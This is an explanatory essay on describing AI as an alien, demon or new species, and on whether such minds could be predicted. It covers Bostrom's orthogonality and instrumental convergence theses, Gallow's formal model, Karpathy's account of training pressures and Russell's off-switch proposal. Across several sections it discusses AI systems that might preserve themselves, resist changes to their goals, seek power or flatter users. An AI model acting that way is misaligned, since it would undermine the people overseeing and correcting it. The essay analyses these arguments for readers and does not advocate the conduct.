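# Alien minds, summoned demons and new species: describing AI as radically unlike us

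## What it means to call an AI alien, and what would make it predictable

Since the 1980s philosophers, engineers and journalists have described artificial intelligence (AI) as a mind unlike the human one, comparing it to an alien, a demon, a new species or a monster in a mask. They use these comparisons to say what people should expect of machines that nobody has built yet or that nobody fully understands. In one of the best known, Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, said in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", as Fox News reported. In another, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, likened them in an interview to aliens whose landing had gone unnoticed because they "speak very good English" (*‘We may be history’*, The Spectator, May 2023).

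Musk was talking about machines that did not yet exist, while Hinton was talking about programs that millions of people had already chatted with. Hinton thought their fluent English disguised how alien they were. Both men forecast trouble, since Musk's demon escapes the man who summoned it and Hinton expects AI systems to seek power. But someone who cannot tell what an alien wants has no obvious ground for saying that it will want power. So either these machines are less alien than the word implies, or there are ways to predict a mind that work even if it is unlike a human one. Hinton returned to the subject in May 2026 with a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Musk had made his remark. MIT's report of the event, *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026), has the same title as the lecture.

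A framing is a comparison that people use to say what kind of thing AI is, and it creates expectations about how AI will behave. Scholars disagree about what the word means, and Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, traces some of the confusion to rival definitions. For the linguist Charles Fillmore, a frame was the background knowledge needed to make sense of a word. Asking whether the Pope is a bachelor is confusing, for example, because "bachelor" presupposes a world in which men of a certain age marry. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson meant something closer to the present use. They argued that a metaphor carries a whole pattern of inference from a familiar thing to an abstract one, so people who think of argument as war attack positions, defend them, and win or lose. A metaphor also emphasizes some features and hides others. Stone's example from AI is the "race", which emphasizes speed over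 safety.

*AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 such comparisons, suggests that talk of aliens draws policymakers' attention to inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception, while talk of demons or gods draws it to a force beyond human understanding or control. How much difference this makes is less clear. The survey cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read of crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order measures, while people who read of it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures, though a smaller majority of them still favoured law and order. The Institute also holds that a metaphor cannot, in some sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable. That may be true, but the expectations people draw from a metaphor can surely be wrong. If someone calls AI an alien and concludes that nobody can forecast its behaviour, evidence could count against that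 conclusion.

### Four respects of unlikeness

The word "alien" is too broad to be useful on its own, because a mind can differ from a human one in its origin, inner workings, goals or behaviour.

An AI can differ from us in its origin, inner workings, goals and behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* that a visitor from another planet would have evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators or its young. Engineers build an AI, and it need not care about any of these. Hinton's example of different inner workings is that thousands of copies of a digital system can share at once whatever one of them learns, whereas people learn from each other slowly and painfully. To illustrate alien goals, Bostrom imagined an AI whose only final aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.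 An AI can also behave oddly even when it converses fluently. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, describes models that excel in complex settings but fail at counting objects. That gap may close, but one would not expect such a pattern of strengths and weaknesses in a person.

An AI that differs from us in one of these respects may not differ in the others. ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, answered a little like a person, and Bostrom cites it as a very simple system in which people nonetheless saw a good deal of intelligence. Its behaviour misled them about its inner workings. This error is called anthropomorphism, which means expecting human thoughts or motives in something without grounds for doing so. A human brain copied into software, by contrast, would have a strange origin but might have entirely ordinary goals. Hinton's remark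 is not a paradox, because he grants that the systems behave like us but denies that their inner workings are like ours. He still needs an argument that this inner difference will at some point affect what the systems do.

### Predicting the outcome without the steps

Predictability also depends on what one is trying to predict. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, illustrates this with a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. A weak player trying to guess the next move can only choose the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess whichever of the two is to play. His belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only his forecast of how the game will end, which puts most of the probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. This class of positions is huge and vague, but it excludes draws and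 wins for Mr G, so the forecast could turn out false.

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict each turn, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be by working forward from their current positions. The passenger can predict the arrival without even knowing where the trip began, but he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the roads.

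A player's moves can be surprising without being strong. Yudkowsky's *Expected creative surprises* shows this with a thought experiment. A computer picks each move at random, using the probabilities that a weak player would assign to Kasparov's options. The weak player then has exactly the same expectations about the computer's next move as about Kasparov's. But the computer will sometimes make a terrible move that Kasparov would never play, so nobody should expect it to do as well as he does. One reader of the post added that an opponent who moves entirely at random is also full of surprises, and each one makes the other player surer of winning. An observer can predict the result from knowing the player's goal and skill, but not from how unpredictable the moves are.

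Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a stronger claim about unpredictability that is compatible with this. He offers what he calls a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its objectives. Even if the proof is sound, it concerns only specific actions, like the turns at the junctions, and doesn't rule out predicting the outcome, like the arrival at the airport.

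Chess is a limited model for predicting an AI because its rules define winning, and everybody knows them. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows it will not reach out and upset the board. An AI that acts in the wider world has no such boundary, and no rules define its goal. If a passenger is wrong about what the friend driving him to the airport wants, the friend's skill makes matters worse, because a skilled driver who wants him to miss the flight will make sure he does. Predicting the outcome of an AI's actions therefore depends on knowing its goals, and it is not obvious how anyone could know them.

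### Three routes to prediction

Bostrom's paper defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. If he is right, we can't infer an AI's goals from its intelligence alone, and a highly intelligent machine might care only about sand. Bostrom argues that such machines could still be predictable, and gives three grounds for forecasting what they would do.

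One basis for predicting an AI's behavior is what Bostrom calls design competence. If the designers succeed in giving the system a particular goal, and the system holds to it stably, then an observer can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that it will do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. The observer might be able to predict this before the machine exists, by knowing who will build it and what they want. The machine need not resemble a person in any respect. But the prediction depends on the designers succeeding and the goal remaining stable, and Bostrom adds in a note that the orthogonality thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a system a goal of one's choosing.

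An AI might also be predictable through inheritance. If it were made directly from a human template, it might keep the template's motives, perhaps even after its makers had enhanced it far beyond human ability. Bostrom urges caution, since the copying or the later enhancement could corrupt the goals. Where inheritance works, though, it would seem to allow better predictions than either of the other grounds, because someone who knew the original person well might guess how the AI would pursue its goals as well as what they were.

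That leaves what Bostrom calls convergent instrumental reasons, which arise because some means are useful for almost any end. An agent with a goal that reaches into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still around, so it has a reason to survive whether or not it values survival itself. It has a similar reason to stop others from changing its goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is the general claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means. An observer could therefore predict part of what a machine will do while knowing almost nothing about its final goals. These predictions also improve as the machine becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice the reasons it has.

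Two of Bostrom's qualifications are easy to overlook. First, an agent can have a reason to do something without craving it. People have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Second, the reasons can be outweighed. For instance, an agent might deliberately change its own goal so that others could trust it to keep a bargain.

Hinton argues that people will let AI systems set sub-goals for the sake of efficiency, and that gaining more power will be among the first, since it makes everything else easier. This partly answers the question of how to predict an alien's behavior, because the argument doesn't require the machine to resemble a human. It applies, however, only if the machine is an agent that pursues some goal with foresight.

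### Where language models fit

Bostrom illustrated inheritance with whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular human brain. He did not discuss systems that learn from human writing, the kind Hinton was describing in 2023. Whether inheritance applies to such a system depends on how people make it.

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, a neural network learns to predict text. Software splits a vast body of writing, most of it by people, into words and parts of words. The network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, reads a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to each piece that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the piece that did come next. In base two, the penalty is 1 for a probability of one half and about 10 for one in a thousand.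 The program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole body of text. The result is a base model, which will continue any text in a plausible way and, as Anthropic's *Assistant axis* describes it, can simulate heroes, villains, philosophers and programmers. In the second stage, post-training, developers set out text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, have the model write the assistant's part, and adjust the numbers further until that part comes out as they want it. The character in the assistant's part is the model's persona, and the same network could produce others. Nobody writes the persona's conduct out as a program, which is why Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes AI assistants as "grown".

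A model made in this way imitates what human minds produce without copying the mechanism that produces it. Bostrom opened his 2012 paper with a warning against anthropomorphism. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, instead recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about AI assistants, because they think a user is dealing with something roughly like a character in a story that the model generates. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so they are judging their own company's products. If they are right, inheritance from people helps to predict how AI assistants behave, by a route that Bostrom did not consider. However, according to heise online's summary, improvements in AI systems increasingly come from post-training, and the larger the share of a system's abilities that comes from there, the less anyone may be able to learn about it from its origins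 in human text.

Design competence looks weak here but not hopeless. Anthropic introduced "character training" with its Claude 3 models. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* quotes the company as saying that its researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour. But Anthropic also concedes that the people who shape the Assistant do not fully know who it is.

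### The framings in order of date

Each framing in the table raises the question of which of the three routes to predicting an AI would still work if the framing were right. People who adopt one of these framings tend to assume an answer without stating it. The dates are for the works and remarks listed, and some of the framings are older. The shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction.

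| When | Who | The claim in a few words |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Nick Bostrom | Humans fill a small corner of the space of possible minds, and an AI could be less human-like than a space alien |
| October 2014 | Elon Musk | To develop AI is to summon a demon |
| From 2022 | Commentators online; later in the Institute for Law & AI's survey | A language model is a shoggoth behind a friendly mask |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Aliens have landed, and their good English hides it |
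| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Digital intelligence may replace biological intelligence as a new stage of evolution |
| February 2026 | Marks and colleagues | An AI assistant is roughly a character in a story that a language model generates |

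## The space of possible minds

The idea that human minds fill a small part of a much larger space is older than the other framings in the table. It began as a research proposal in "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Aaron Sloman, which the science writer Philip Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman started from the fact that there is "not just one sort of mind". Adults differ from infants, and both differ from chimpanzees and mice. Even identical computers can behave very differently when they run different programs. He asked researchers to list what various systems can and can't do, and then to explain which mechanisms give them those abilities, instead of looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without, which he thought fruitless. He expected the resulting space to have many gaps and "not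 two but many extremes", rather than to form a line from less mind to more or a pair of boxes, and to include cases as simple as a thermostat.

Most of the contrasts Sloman used to divide up the space of possible minds concern machinery. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) lists them, including whether a system works serially or in parallel, whether it can model other minds, and whether it can put off a goal or must act at once. Sloman thought that minds unlike ours could be understood, and nothing in these contrasts suggests otherwise. In *Can we design a mind*, slides for a 2002 talk, he defended the view that the space of designs has "an intelligible structure" against people who regard evolved minds as a tangle of mechanisms that happen to work. Doyle's *The Foundations of Psychology* similarly takes all possible organisations for minds as its subject, and hardly touches on modern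 psychology. Murray Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, borrowed Sloman's phrase, put extraterrestrial and artificial minds in the same space as animals, and asked how consciousness is distributed through it.

### From a research proposal to a warning

In a June 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky used a similar map for a different purpose. People kept asking him what artificial intelligences would be like, and he called this a trick question because it treats AIs as a natural class. Humans form such a class because they share one brain architecture. The word "AI" covers so much more that he compared it to a word for everything that isn't a duck. His map shows mind design space, the set of all possible minds, as a sphere in which humanity is a tiny dot. Around the dot he drew an ellipse of enhanced minds that we would still recognise as people, then a larger region for whatever those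 minds might grow into. The rest of the sphere holds minds too odd for any of these groups. The sphere sits within a wider space of optimisation processes. Natural selection lies in that space but outside the sphere, because it produces complicated organisms without thinking.

In a 2008 passage that Bostrom quotes, Yudkowsky illustrates the error he wanted to prevent with old science fiction magazine covers, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked why a giant bug would find a woman attractive. Without thinking about the monster's mind, he took his own attraction for a property of the woman that any observer would notice. Yudkowsky thinks people do something similar when they predict an AI's behavior by putting themselves in its place. They ask what they would do, or think of a reason not to do something, and take the answer for a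 fact about machines.

Yudkowsky supported the warning by counting possible minds. Suppose a mind's complete makeup could be written as a string of bits (zeros and ones), and consider only minds that take a trillion bits or fewer to describe. There are roughly two to the trillionth power such strings, a number with about 300 billion digits. The claim that all these minds do X is false if even one does not, so it has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. The claim that at least one mind does X has equally many chances to be true. One should therefore resist saying that all minds do something or that none do.

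This is good advice about the words "all" and "none", but the counting argument behind it is weaker than it looks, because not every string describes a mind and the chances are not independent. One commenter objected that the reasoning suits only certain kinds of property. The claim that no mind's description ends in a zero must have an enormous number of counterexamples, but the claim that every mind which plans well keeps track of its surroundings may have none, however many minds there are, if planning well requires it. Another commenter proposed, as a rare truth about all minds, that no intelligent being can predict its own actions.

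The number of possible minds is also a reason to doubt some alarming forecasts. "Every AI will try to gain power" is a claim about a very broad class of minds, so it has as many possible counterexamples as "every AI will be kind". Anyone predicting trouble therefore has to say "most" or "probably", and the number of possible minds does not support those weaker claims without some further assumption.

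Bostrom's 2012 paper opens with the same picture. The personalities of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but he thinks this is only because we are used to comparing humans with one another. Someone who saw their brains side by side might be unable to tell which was whose. An alien that evolved in a social species might even resent free-riders or worry about its reputation, so Bostrom claims that an AI can have far less human-like motives than a space alien.

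But whether Arendt and Hill are close neighbours, or an AI is far from us, depends on which differences one counts. Bostrom concedes in a note that differences that look small can greatly affect how a thing functions. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested in a post that two AIs could have less in common than a person has with a petunia, because people and petunias share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that evolution has barely changed in two billion years. Phil Goetz replied in the comments that ATP synthase is a building block, and that life makes very different things from the same blocks. Every English document contains the word "the", but that does not make *Hamlet* and an English restaurant menu more alike than an English novel and a Russian one. By the same reasoning, two minds made of quite different parts might do much the same things.

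### Yampolskiy's infinite list

Yampolskiy tried to define the space of possible minds precisely. He treats every mind as a program, since he holds that a materialist must accept that software could accurately simulate a human or animal mind. A program is a string of bits, which can be read as a whole number, so each mind has its own number, although not every number encodes a mind. To prove that there are infinitely many minds, he takes a mind M with a favourite number N, copies it, and changes the copy's favourite number to N + 1. Repeating this step gives an endless series of minds. Because each mind corresponds to a whole number, all minds could be listed in order. The roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived make up a finite part of that list.

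If one accepts that a single new fact makes a new mind, the proof seems sound, but it shows little about how strange those minds are. The minds in the series differ only in their favourite number. If M is a software copy of somebody's brain with memory to spare, they are all about as human as M. There would then be infinitely many human-like minds too, so the existence of infinitely many minds does not imply that most of them are alien.

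He also argues that, since a human mind has only a finite number of states, some minds must have too many states for any human to understand fully. That may be so, but forecasting what a mind will do rarely requires understanding it fully. A chess player can expect Kasparov to win without fully understanding Kasparov's mind.

### From "could" to "probably"

The reasoning these writers share is something like the following, although none of them sets it out in quite this form.

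1. The space of possible minds is vast.
2. All human minds lie in a tiny part of it.
3. An AI could lie anywhere in the space.
4. So what humans are like is no guide to what an AI will be like.

In 2008, Yudkowsky nearly summed up the argument in one sentence, writing that the "enormous space of possibilities" "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes the line in *Instrumental Divergence*, approving of its caution, and then scrutinizes the claims people base on it.

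The problem is that "no guide" can mean two things. It might mean that nobody may assume an AI resembles people without a reason to expect the resemblance. This follows from the premises, and it is all that Yudkowsky concluded from the map in his post, where he told readers to look at what results from a particular mind's makeup. The phrase might also mean that an AI will probably be very unlike people, but the premises don't support this because they are about which minds are possible, not how probable each one is. The stronger conclusion needs the further premise that the people who build AI are about as likely to end up in one part of the space as in another. Almost every possible sequence of a thousand letters is gibberish, yet almost every page in a library makes sense, because people do not write by drawing letters at random.

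The rarity of human-like designs among possible minds does not determine how likely a builder is to produce one. Suppose there are 2²⁰ possible designs, a little over a million, and 2¹⁰ of them, or 1,024, are human-like. If a builder picks one uniformly at random, the probability of getting a human-like design is 2¹⁰ ÷ 2²⁰, or about 0.1%. Now suppose the builder uses a training process that puts 90% of its probability evenly on a region of 2¹¹ designs that includes all the human-like ones. Half the designs in that region are human-like, so the probability of getting one is 0.9 × ½, or 45%, even though human-like designs are as rare in the whole space as before.

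Enlarging the space does not change how often training produces a human-like design. With 2⁴⁰ possible designs, a uniform random draw finds a human-like one about once in a billion tries, while the training process still finds one 45% of the time. The vastness of the space, the argument's most impressive premise, is irrelevant once we know which designs builders tend to produce.

The invented numbers are not evidence about real training. One could equally suppose that the favoured region contains no human-like designs and that the other 10% of the probability is spread evenly across everything outside it. With the original 2²⁰ designs, the chance then falls to about 0.01%, a tenth of the chance from picking blindly. Two people could therefore agree on every premise about the space and still disagree by a factor of thousands about the result.

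The difficulty is worse with Yampolskiy's infinite list, because the minds on it can't all be equally probable. Their probabilities must add up to one, but equal probabilities would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were larger. Anyone who speaks of a typical mind must therefore give some minds more weight than others. One could favour short programs, for example by cutting a design's weight to a quarter for each extra bit in its description, so that a design ten bits shorter than another would count about a million times as much. But that weighting is a choice, and someone who chose differently could get a different typical mind.

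### Objections and replies

Readers raised doubts of this kind as soon as Yudkowsky posted his map. One asked whether he would ever give a reason to believe in the space. Another complained that he had given examples of minds and non-minds but no definition of a mind. A later reader held that minds would become more alike as they became more intelligent, because anything that pursues goals effectively has to approximate the same decision theory. He thought that curiosity and even altruism might be common endpoints. Someone answered that simple selfishness looked like an endpoint too. That seems a fair reply, because even if intelligent minds do converge, they might not converge on anything we would like.

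Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) responds to an interview in which Yudkowsky said that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope argues that the complexity of mind space is misleading, because real-world intelligences are likely to occupy a much smaller and less diverse region of it. He also holds that human values are not very complex and that current training methods could give them to an AI. One could accept the first claim but not the second, since even a small region might be far from human minds.

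Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) looks for holes in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. Her outline of that argument opens with the claim that any given superhuman system is likely to pursue goals, because goal-directed systems would be valuable, for instance economically, and because training may produce them even when nobody intends it. These reasons concern what people will want to build and what their methods tend to produce, neither of which can be inferred from the number of possible minds. Jenner and Treutlein's *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022) answers her point by point, and argues that an AI's values could differ from ours by more than people commonly acknowledge. This disagreement is about which minds training produces, and neither side could settle it from the size of the space of possible minds.

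Bostrom does give one reason to expect that builders will miss the human region, which is that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi for ever, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal in code, but less obvious for goals in general. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post argued over whether even a paperclip is simple. One claimed that paperclips would be harder to specify than human values. Another replied with a short instruction to put three bends in ten centimetres of steel wire at specified points. Others wondered whether a staple would count, or a one-pound figurine of a paperclip, and suspected that people find the category easy only because they already know which differences matter to them. How hard a goal is to write down may also have little to do with how hard it is for a system to learn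 from examples. Whether a network trained on human text acquires human-like goals is a further question.

### Orthogonality and the random agent

The orthogonality thesis is also a claim about which minds are possible, and Bostrom allows some exceptions to it. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

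Bostrom draws part of his support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything there is to know and still not want what we want. Even if Hume was wrong and beliefs can motivate by themselves, Bostrom's claim would hold if a strong enough desire could override those motives. He also borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it will happen on a Tuesday. We might well call this man irrational, but he could be excellent at planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

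Even if all this is true, it leaves open which goals AIs will have. The instrumental convergence thesis seems to avoid this problem, because it holds that an agent will probably want to survive and gather resources whatever its final goals are. Gallow tests this idea mathematically. His target is Bostrom's 2014 claim that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine.

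He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. A "world" is a way for everything to turn out, and there are finitely many of them. Sia's desires are a function D, which assigns to each world W a number that is higher the better W would satisfy her. The set of all such functions is Gallow's formal version of mind design space. When Sia considers an act A, she multiplies D(W) for each world by the probability of that world if she does A, written P_A(W), and adds up the products:

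expected utility of A = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

Sia then does whichever act scores highest. Gallow assumes that a world includes what Sia did to bring it about, so she can care about her actions as well as their results. Many earlier formal studies of the thesis assumed otherwise. Gallow thinks his assumption fits real agents better, since a machine that values calculating pi might not want to stop calculating to seize resources.

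He grants for the sake of argument that chance picks Sia's desires. This means we have no more reason to expect her to like one world than another. She is as likely to like a world more than average by a given amount as less than average by the same amount, and we learn nothing about how much she likes one world from how much she likes another. If Sia has just two options, she is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever they are, so there is no bias towards survival or anything else.

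When Sia has three or more options, she is more likely to choose some than others. Suppose that our uncertainty about D follows the same bell curve for every world, with standard deviation σ. Our uncertainty about the expected utility of an act A then has a standard deviation of σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²). The square root is 1 if A is certain to bring about one particular world, and √(4 × 1/16), or ½, if A might lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. The possible expected utilities of the certain act are therefore spread twice as widely, which makes it more likely to be the best option. It is also more likely to be the worst, but this does not reduce its chance of being chosen, because Sia only takes the best. So she leans towards acts that leave less to chance, though the lean can be slight. In Gallow's illustration, the three acts have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen.

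Sia will also tend to keep the desires she has. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or replace them now with new ones that will make her choose *a*. Keeping them gets her whichever of two worlds she prefers, while replacing them gets her one world, fixed in advance. The better of two random draws usually beats a third, and does so two times in three if all three come from the same distribution. This tendency is also on Bostrom's list.

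The arithmetic is similar for acts that leave more choices open. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. Suppose there are ten prizes, she must end up with one, and she is equally likely to prefer any of them. There is then a nine-in-ten chance that she prefers a later prize to the first and waits for it.

Gallow uses a further example to argue that this is not a taste for power or for staying alive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing allows more choices later, an agent with random desires will very probably play.

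Gallow finds that Sia, the superintelligence he imagines, has no bias towards survival as such, or towards self-improvement, new technology or resources. If anything, improving herself leaves more to chance, because she cannot foresee what she will choose once she is more intelligent. He objects to inferring that she will try to get something because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his own ends, he points out, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, since he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get such things with little sacrifice. But what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so this reply assumes something about her desires. He adds that even an act favoured by a bias may be very improbable. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more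 likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is not at all likely to pick either.

I think Bostrom's defenders can still object to how Gallow draws the desires. Sia's liking for each world is independent of her liking for every other, even when two worlds differ by a single paperclip. Agents with recognisable goals have more orderly preferences. An agent that wants paperclips ranks worlds largely by how many paperclips they contain, and it would find raw materials and factories useful in a great many situations. A defender can therefore say that Gallow sampled from the wrong population. That may be right, but the defender can then no longer claim to be forecasting from ignorance, because he is relying on a view about what sorts of goals AIs will have, and he needs evidence for it.

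Gallow himself questions the random draw. He suggests that if people train Sia for a task, she is more likely to want to do that task than to have any other desire in the space, and that she might have no desires at all. Hinton's forecast that AI systems will seek power needs the same kind of support, since it rests on a claim about how people will use them.

### Placing language models by what shaped them

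In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) also describes a space of possible minds, but places minds in it according to the pressures that formed them. He treats all animals, including humans, as a single point or "a little cloud", because one kind of process produced them. An animal has to keep its body alive in a dangerous world. Natural selection gave it drives for power, status and reproduction, and quick responses such as fear and disgust, while life in groups made it good at reading others.

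Developers, by contrast, train a language model mostly to imitate human text. Reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards the model for succeeding at set tasks, then makes it tend to guess what the task is and how to collect the reward. Companies also test versions on large numbers of users and keep the ones that bring people back, which Karpathy thinks makes models flatter their users. He also attributes models' uneven abilities to these training pressures. An animal that fails at any essential task may die, so evolution favours general competence, whereas a model that miscounts the letters in a word faces no comparable penalty. He considers the objective the most important of the differences he lists, which include the hardware and the learning method.

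On this account, a model has no inborn drive to survive like the one evolution gave animals. It could still act to preserve itself, since Bostrom's instrumental reasons do not depend on inborn drives. Karpathy offers no measurements either, and he writes that a model "deeply craves" an upvote even though the same post warns readers against thinking of it as an animal. His explanation can be tested, however. If developers stopped selecting models for popularity and the flattery continued undiminished, that would be evidence against it.

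A model's place in the space of possible minds can also change. In an interview quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Karpathy says developers start from "a different point" than evolution did, and thinks they can and should make their systems somewhat more animal-like over time. Forecasts based on present training methods may therefore stop being accurate when those methods change.

In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the synopsis of a talk, Ball (2026) argues that we need to stop treating the human mind as the standard for all others, and that current AI forces us to take this wider view. The idea of a space of possible minds suits that purpose, because anyone who accepts it can't argue that an AI will be kind because wise people are kind, or greedy because people are greedy, without explaining what would make a machine so. But the idea gives us no way to work out how probable kindness or greed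 is. Yampolskiy came near to recognising this in 2014, when he proposed a new field, "intellectology", which would study, among other things, how evolution and design choices make some regions of the space more crowded than others. Yet he was already confident that the field would highlight the inhumanity of most possible minds and the danger of putting them in charge. Most possible minds may well be inhuman, but to forecast what a particular AI will do, we have to know how its developers made it.

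## The comparison with an alien civilisation

Comparing AI with visitors from another planet leaves out its developers and their methods, because nobody makes aliens, but the comparison has lasted. Its best-known version comes from an article that the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in spring 2014 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. The film *Transcendence*, about a superintelligent machine, was in cinemas at the time, and the four worried that people would dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

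The Huffington Post published the article in April, and Wei had quoted it on his blog by the 22nd, in *We should take Skynet seriously*. The Independent printed a slightly different version on 1 May. In it, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) argue that no physical law prevents particles from computing better than those in a human brain do. A machine more intelligent than people could then design a better machine, which could design an even better one. They write that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

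They then ask readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation has sent a message saying "We'll arrive in a few decades". They doubt that humanity would answer "OK, call us when you get here" and promise to leave the lights on. But they think people are treating AI more or less that way, since little serious research on the risks is done outside four non-profit institutes. One of these, the Future of Life Institute, was new, and Tegmark had helped to found it. In the Huffington Post version, the aliens send a text message.

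Russell turned the story into an exchange of emails in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). As TIME retells it, the aliens write, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years", and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. Russell has also said, according to the NZ Herald, that superintelligent AI is more likely to arrive than the aliens. He told TIME that "humanity returned to the office" at the end of March 2023, the month in which he and more than 30,000 other people signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

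### What the aliens and the machines have in common

In both cases people know that something is coming and expect it to be more capable than they are. They don't know what it will want, and they are doing very little about it.

The date of arrival is less certain for AI than for the aliens, who announce theirs. Literary Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will* cites a survey that asked hundreds of experts when they expected human-level AI. Their median optimistic answer was 2022 and their median pessimistic answer was 2075. The article quotes the alien message to argue that people should act anyway, as they should on climate change without knowing exactly how severe it will be.

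People also dispute whether AI will be more powerful than humans, as the aliens are in the story. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes Russell's answer from *Human Compatible*. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's argument people are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

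Hawking met a related objection in December 2014, after he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself faster than humans can evolve. Royston Ingram, reporting the remark for Imperial College London, named Shanahan among many academics with a less pessimistic outlook. Another academic replied that Hawking was wrong, because computers will in all likelihood never match every human mental ability, but also right, because machines that fall short could still threaten humanity, for instance as autonomous weapons. The second point seems to me to matter more, since neither alien visitors nor machines would have to surpass people at everything to be dangerous.

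### Where the comparison breaks

The largest difference is that people build AI. People could not choose what the aliens want, but Russell devotes two chapters of the same book to choosing what a machine wants. He proposes that the machine treat its owner's commands as evidence about a goal that it can only estimate. Suppose such a robot, told to make paperclips, starts turning the owner's dog into paperclips, and the owner reaches for the off switch. The robot would take this as a sign that it had misjudged the goal, and would let him switch it off.

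Slate Star Codex also describes a difficulty with Russell's proposal. The robot must start with a range of preferences its owner might have. If the range is too narrow, the robot can never discover the true preference, and if it includes every conceivable preference, the robot can't generalise from anything it sees. Russell admits that there is "no working example" of a system that solves this. His proposal may fail, but nobody could even attempt it with alien visitors, who would arrive with their aims already formed.

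Developers can also inspect an AI. They have every number in the network, and they can run the same system a thousand times in invented situations before anyone relies on it. But having the numbers doesn't mean they understand them. In a July 2025 interview with Hinton, the journalist Nicholas Thompson cited an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that understanding how the models work is the most important thing in AI. Amodei would have little reason to argue this if researchers already understood them well.

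People can delay an AI too. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause in AI development, and its addressees could have agreed to one, whereas sending such a letter to an approaching alien fleet would be absurd. Competing companies and governments may be unwilling to wait, but the date of arrival still depends on human decisions. This is not entirely reassuring, because people can also bring the date forward, and companies have a financial incentive to do so that would not exist with aliens.

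Finally, language models learn mostly from human writing, whereas aliens would have a history of their own. If Bostrom's idea of inheritance applies to these systems at all, it gives people a way to predict them that would not work for aliens.

### A reason to prepare, whatever is coming

These differences do little to weaken the 2014 argument, because its conclusion was only that people should prepare. Russell makes the same case without aliens. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered by imagining that astronomers had found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, since nobody can know in advance how long a solution will take. The case for starting early is as strong with an asteroid, which has no aims, as it was with the aliens.

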